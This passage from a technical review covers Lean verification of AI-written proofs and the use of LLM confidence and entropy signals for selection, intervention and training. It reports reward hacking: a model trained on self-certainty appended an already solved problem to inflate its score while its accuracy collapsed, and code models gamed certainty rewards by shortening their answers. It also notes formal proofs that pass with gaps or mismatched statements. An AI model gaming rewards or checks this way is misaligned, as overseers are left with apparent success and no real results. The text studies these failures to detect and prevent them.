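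OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why the exact statement matters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, it shows that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity, a breakdown of the smooth flow, in finite time. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version, which anyone can check. OpenAI says the result establishes statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the proof must use such a force, and it doesn't settle whether a singularity can form without one. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted "the Navier–Stokes proof" could easily miss this limit.

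Definitions need the same attention. Statement C says that, for some starting flow and force, no smooth solution exists. If a Lean definition of "solution" accidentally contained conditions that nothing could satisfy, the theorem would be easy to prove but irrelevant to fluids. One safeguard is to prove in Lean that known solutions meet the definition. Another is to be suspicious of easy proofs. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) instructs AI auditors to treat an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof as a sign that the formal statement is wrong.

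A Lean file can also compile with gaps in the proof, because Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing part and gives a warning. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, summarises four criteria from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: the formal statement should match a trusted version, the code should compile cleanly, it should prove exactly that statement, and an independent kernel should accept the proof.

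There is little evidence on how often formal statements fail to match the original theorems. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), one author reviewed seven machine-written formalisations that had compiled and found that three didn't match. One had a `sorry` in its central definition, one covered only one direction of an equivalence, and one replaced the probability event and measure with trivial versions. In *M2F* (2026), a system for translating mathematical texts into Lean, people who checked the textbook theorems didn't have to change any of the statements. *M2F* still relies on human review because a model that reviews a statement can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

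## What happens when models are selected or trained on these signals?

A signal that predicts errors in a model's ordinary output can stop predicting them once people use it to choose solutions or train models. For example, looping text gets high confidence scores. This barely affects how well confidence predicts errors as long as such text is rare, but selecting or training for high confidence will favour it.

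The risk depends on how people use the signal. If they use it to select among finished solutions, they can only get something the model already wrote. Intervention changes a solution while the model is writing it. Training changes the model, which may then produce high-scoring text that it almost never wrote before training.

### Choosing among finished solutions

DeepConf uses confidence to change a majority vote. Fu and colleagues sampled 512 traces per problem and gave each answer a the weight

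V(a) = Σ C_t, summed over the traces t that end in a,

where C_t is the confidence of the trace. They also tried letting only the most confident 10% or 90% of traces vote.

Weighting votes by confidence does little on its own, because confidence varies much less between answers than the number of votes does. Suppose 300 traces give a wrong answer with an average confidence of 16, and 212 give the right one with an average of 17. The weighted totals are 4,800 and 3,604, so the wrong answer still wins. Keeping only the 51 most confident traces, about a tenth of the total, can reverse the result if most of them are right. In the experiments, weighting by mean confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, while filtering sometimes changed it a lot.

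A second version saves computation by stopping poor traces early. It completes 16 traces per problem and uses their lowest-window confidence to set a threshold. It then abandons any new trace that falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the vote weight. The table gives accuracy for the strict setting, which aims to keep the top 10%:

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Top 10% by tail confidence | Early stopping | Tokens saved by early stopping |
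|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 76.2% |

Filtering by tail confidence beat the plain vote in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark and did worse in the other three. Most of the benefit went to DeepSeek-8B, which gained 5.5 points on average, compared with 0.4 for Qwen3-32B and 0.6 for GPT-OSS-120B. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to confident wrong answers. They repeated each test 64 times, but always with the same problems, only about 30 per competition.

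Some of the token savings come from stopping once the answers agree, rather than from confidence. The plain vote could have stopped this way too, but it always used 512 traces. In Mallappa's audit of a much smaller model, filtering hardly changed the vote, and early stopping was not clearly better than generating fewer solutions.

### Rewriting uncertain passages

REWIND, the method that Ding and colleagues built on their entropy findings, uses uncertainty to decide where to rewrite a solution. It extends an existing method that writes a solution in up to 16 blocks. After each block, that method makes ten attempts to cut the text at a random point and regenerate what follows. REWIND then makes one more attempt:

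1. It finds the token with the highest entropy.
2. It looks back up to five tokens for the largest rise in entropy, since the peak may come slightly after the choice that caused it.
3. It moves the cut back to just after a full stop, line break or similar boundary, if there is one in the preceding ten tokens.
4. It regenerates the text after the cut and decides whether to keep the new version.

The decision in step 4 uses a score S, the sum of 4 log p − log q over the tokens after the cut, where p is the model's probability for the token and q is the probability with which the software sampled it. If the new text scores higher, REWIND keeps it. Otherwise it keeps it with probability exp(S_new − S_old). The software samples at a temperature of 0.25, which makes q proportional to p⁴, so each position's contribution simplifies to

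log Σ p(v)⁴, summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

This is zero when one token is certain, −0.42 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and −2.08 when they have 0.5 each. REWIND therefore tends to keep whichever version the model was more certain about while writing, without checking whether the new text is right.

REWIND nevertheless had the highest accuracy in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, beating random cuts alone by 0.5 to 10 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 66.8% with a single attempt, 72.6% with random cuts and 77.6% with REWIND. The 10-point gain was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 and amounts to three more problems solved out of 30.

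The location of the cut seems to matter. Accuracy on MATH500 was 73.2% when the extra attempt started at a random boundary, 74.2% when it started near the entropy peak, 75.2% when it started at a random position in the window before the peak, and 77.6% with REWIND. The 2.4-point gap between the last two is surprisingly large, because both methods choose positions within a few tokens of each other and then move back to a boundary, which may often be the same one. Chance could explain part of that gap.

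Compared with random cuts alone, REWIND corrected an average of 46 MATH500 answers per run and got 21 wrong that had been right. About a third of its remaining failures were confident errors without a clear entropy spike, and the rest were errors it detected but couldn't repair. It generated 9.3 times as many tokens as a single attempt. The main comparison includes choosing the most likely of ten solutions but not a majority vote, which would be a stronger use of the same computation.

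*TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) intervenes when a small model is too certain. The small model writes most of the steps, and a larger one rewrites any step in which more than 85% of tokens have a perplexity below 1.05, meaning a probability above about 0.95. The larger model also writes the opening steps and takes over when hesitation words appear in several steps in a row. The researchers chose the confidence rule after examining 160 solutions to ten problems on which small models did much worse than large ones. The rule applied to 94.6% of the clearly wrong steps and 38.1% of all steps.

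Most of the steps the rule flags could still be correct. If 5% of all steps were wrong, only about one in eight flagged steps would be wrong. But the combined method matched the larger model's accuracy, and the small model wrote 1.7 to 4.8 times as much of the text as it did in an earlier method where the larger model checked every step.

REWIND and *TrigReason* use opposite signals, but their results are compatible. A model can often fix an uncertain passage by regenerating it, but it is likely to repeat a confident error unless a larger model takes over.

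### Rewarding certainty without correct answers

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, went further and used self-certainty as the only reward in training. Their method, Intuitor, samples seven solutions to a problem and makes the ones with above-average self-certainty more likely. If all seven are wrong, it still reinforces the most certain of them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems and compared it with the same model trained by GRPO on correct answers:

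| Test | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

In mathematics, training on certainty worked almost as well as training on correct answers, and in programming it worked better. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of that gain must come from learning to answer in the expected form.

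In the same study, a model learned to exploit the reward when a frozen copy of the original model calculated self-certainty. After about 100 steps, the trained model began appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. The easy text raised the average certainty, while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model was updated along with the trained one. After training with the updated scorer, self-certainty still separated right from wrong MATH500 answers, and did so more clearly than in the model trained on correct answers. The comparison pools different problems, so part of the separation may reflect differences in problem difficulty.

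Other studies also found early gains, but these did not always last. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded low entropy and reported that instruction-tuned models from several families improved on mathematics and science questions. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards on Qwen models. Base models generally improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, in some cases to below where they started, although Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better. Models that were already instruction-tuned gained little, which conflicts with the first study. Differences in training settings or stopping points might explain the conflict.

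Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that a model's certainty can rise as its accuracy falls. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with Intuitor, its self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero. In one solution from late in training, a model repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already calculated 284/2 = 142. Its self-certainty was higher than before its accuracy fell.

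In code reasoning, models exploited certainty rewards by writing less. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that these rewards cut responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, while repetition rose at least 17-fold. With rewards for correct answers, responses still averaged about 5,300 tokens and repetition barely changed. Certainty rewards can therefore favour padding in one setting and very short answers in another.

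### How training uses up the signal

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards based only on a model's own output sharpen its initial preferences. Suppose a model faces 100 problems with two possible answers each. It initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70 problems and 0.4 on the other 30, so its expected accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give the answer that was initially more probable, accuracy rises to 70%, but it now always gets the other 30 problems wrong.

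Training removes the signal. If each solution's score is the probability of its answer, the AUROC is 0.69 before training. After training, every answer has a probability of 1, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The model is more accurate, but its confidence no longer helps identify its errors.

Sharpening explains why accuracy rises and then levels off, but not why it falls to zero. The reward covers every token, so a model can keep raising its score by making its text shorter or more repetitive after its answers have settled. He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell with every such reward they tested. The timing depended mainly on whether the original model's confidence matched its accuracy. They found training on small sets of problems safer and recommend it for adapting a model to a particular test.

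Lu and colleagues delayed the decline by making the reward harder to earn. They rank each solution's tokens by self-certainty and compare solutions at ten levels of the ranking. A solution beats another if it is more certain at eight or more levels, and it earns the reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. This prevents a few very certain passages from raising the whole score. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on training problems fell from 75% midway through training to 71% at the end, while under Intuitor it fell from 69% to 25%. The method still cannot recognise a wrong answer that has high certainty at every level.

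Even ordinary training on correct answers can lower entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which rewarding successful attempts makes their tokens more likely, so the model explores less and finds fewer new successes. In the code study, rewards for correct answers lowered a measure of entropy only from 1.05 to 0.92, while certainty rewards lowered it to between 0.10 and 0.21. Anyone who sets a confidence threshold before such training should still recheck it afterwards.

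### Rewarding drops in entropy

ERR+ avoids rewarding confident errors by paying its entropy bonus only when the final answer is correct. Jiang and colleagues define the score as

ERR = Σ max(H_(t−1) − H_t − 0.01, 0) / log(T + 1),

summed over the T tokens of the reasoning trace. A correct solution earns 1 + 0.3 · ERR, up to a maximum of 1.5, and an incorrect one earns 0.1. A second phase of training rewards correct solutions for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

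The formula rewards each drop in entropy, even if entropy doesn't fall overall. Entropies of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 nats score 0.66, while a steady fall from 0.80 to 0.20 nats in steps of 0.15 scores 0.31. A model could therefore raise its score by becoming uncertain more often.

Jiang and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K and tested them on five benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | ERR+ |
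|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.0% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.2% | 79.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.3% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.0% | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The 68.4% is from the best of four training runs, which averaged 66.1%. That average is still about two points above the result of training on correct answers alone. ERR+ also shortened the solutions of all four models. Four of the five benchmarks were not in the training data, so the gain isn't limited to GSM8K.

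It is less clear that the entropy bonus caused it. After the first phase, the rewarded drops on GSM8K totalled 280.8 per trace, and traces averaged 1,612 tokens. The formula then gives an ERR of about 38 and a bonus of 11.4, far above the cap of 0.5. Nearly every correct solution would therefore receive the same total reward of 1.5, so the bonus couldn't favour one over another. This doesn't explain why changing the divisor from log(T + 1) to T or √T greatly reduced accuracy, so the software may scale the score differently from the published formula.

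The check for exploitation is also weak. Jiang and colleagues point out that total rises in entropy stayed about equal to total drops, but this is nearly always true of a long series that starts and ends at similar levels. They also report that entropy changed direction fewer times per trace, 610 with ERR+ compared with 1,013 with ordinary training, but the traces were shorter too. Using the average lengths on GSM8K, the rate was about 0.44 changes per token with ordinary training and 0.46 with ERR+.

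### Penalising uncertainty and hesitation

Penalising high entropy can reduce accuracy, which suggests that high entropy does not only mark bad reasoning. Jiang and colleagues compared ERR+ with PEAR, which penalises average entropy in the reasoning trace. PEAR shortened the solutions of all four models. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 82.0% to 77.2% for Qwen3-8B, with the largest losses on AIME24, so the penalty changed more than style in these models. The two DeepSeek distilled models improved slightly, by 0.6 and 0.8 points.

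Penalising entropy can also remove words that introduce a check or a reason. Zhang and colleagues found in *No Free Lunch* that entropy minimisation made connecting words such as "but", "wait", "since" and "because" less frequent. They think this explains why accuracy later declined. The timing fits, but the training also changed the text in other ways that could explain the decline. The experiments in which Kim and colleagues removed expressions of doubt are more direct evidence that losing such words can reduce accuracy.

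Uncertain passages can make good training material. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, scored worked solutions by adding up the entropy of the most uncertain 0.5% of their tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base separately on different fifths of the solutions and tested it on competition mathematics. Average accuracy was 31.3% with the highest-scoring fifth, 23.9% with a random fifth and 11.8% with the lowest-scoring fifth. Training on all the solutions gave 31.8%. Length explains much of the highest-scoring fifth's advantage, because longer solutions have more tokens to add up, and training on the longest fifth gave 29.1%. Still, keeping only the lowest-scoring solutions would have discarded the most useful ones.

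### How to tell whether reasoning improved

Higher accuracy after training can come from better formatting, shorter answers that fit the output limit, or a higher probability of answers the model was already likely to give. A convincing test would compare the new reward with training on correct answers alone, with several runs of each, and would count formatting failures separately from wrong answers.

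It would also use tasks unlike the training data. *CEDAR-GRPO* is a useful example. It trained four models to find explanations for evidence, rewarding correct answers, coverage of the evidence, and reasoning from evidence to explanation. On 11 other tasks, including medical diagnosis and debugging, all four models did better than when rewarded for correct answers alone, by an average of 2.7 points. The researchers avoided rewards that a model could easily raise by hedging or writing more. In the model whose traces they analysed, expressions of uncertainty became more frequent even though they weren't rewarded, so better performance didn't require a more confident style.

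Evaluations need to check each step because a model can get more answers right through invalid reasoning. Graders who don't know which model wrote each solution could compare, before and after training, the share of solutions with correct answers that contain an invalid step. Their grades should not depend on the score used as the reward.

Finally, researchers could test whether the signal still predicts errors by comparing its within-problem AUROC before and after training, controlling for length. Sharpening leaves fewer problems with both right and wrong attempts, so they would need enough new problems that the trained model solves only some of the time.
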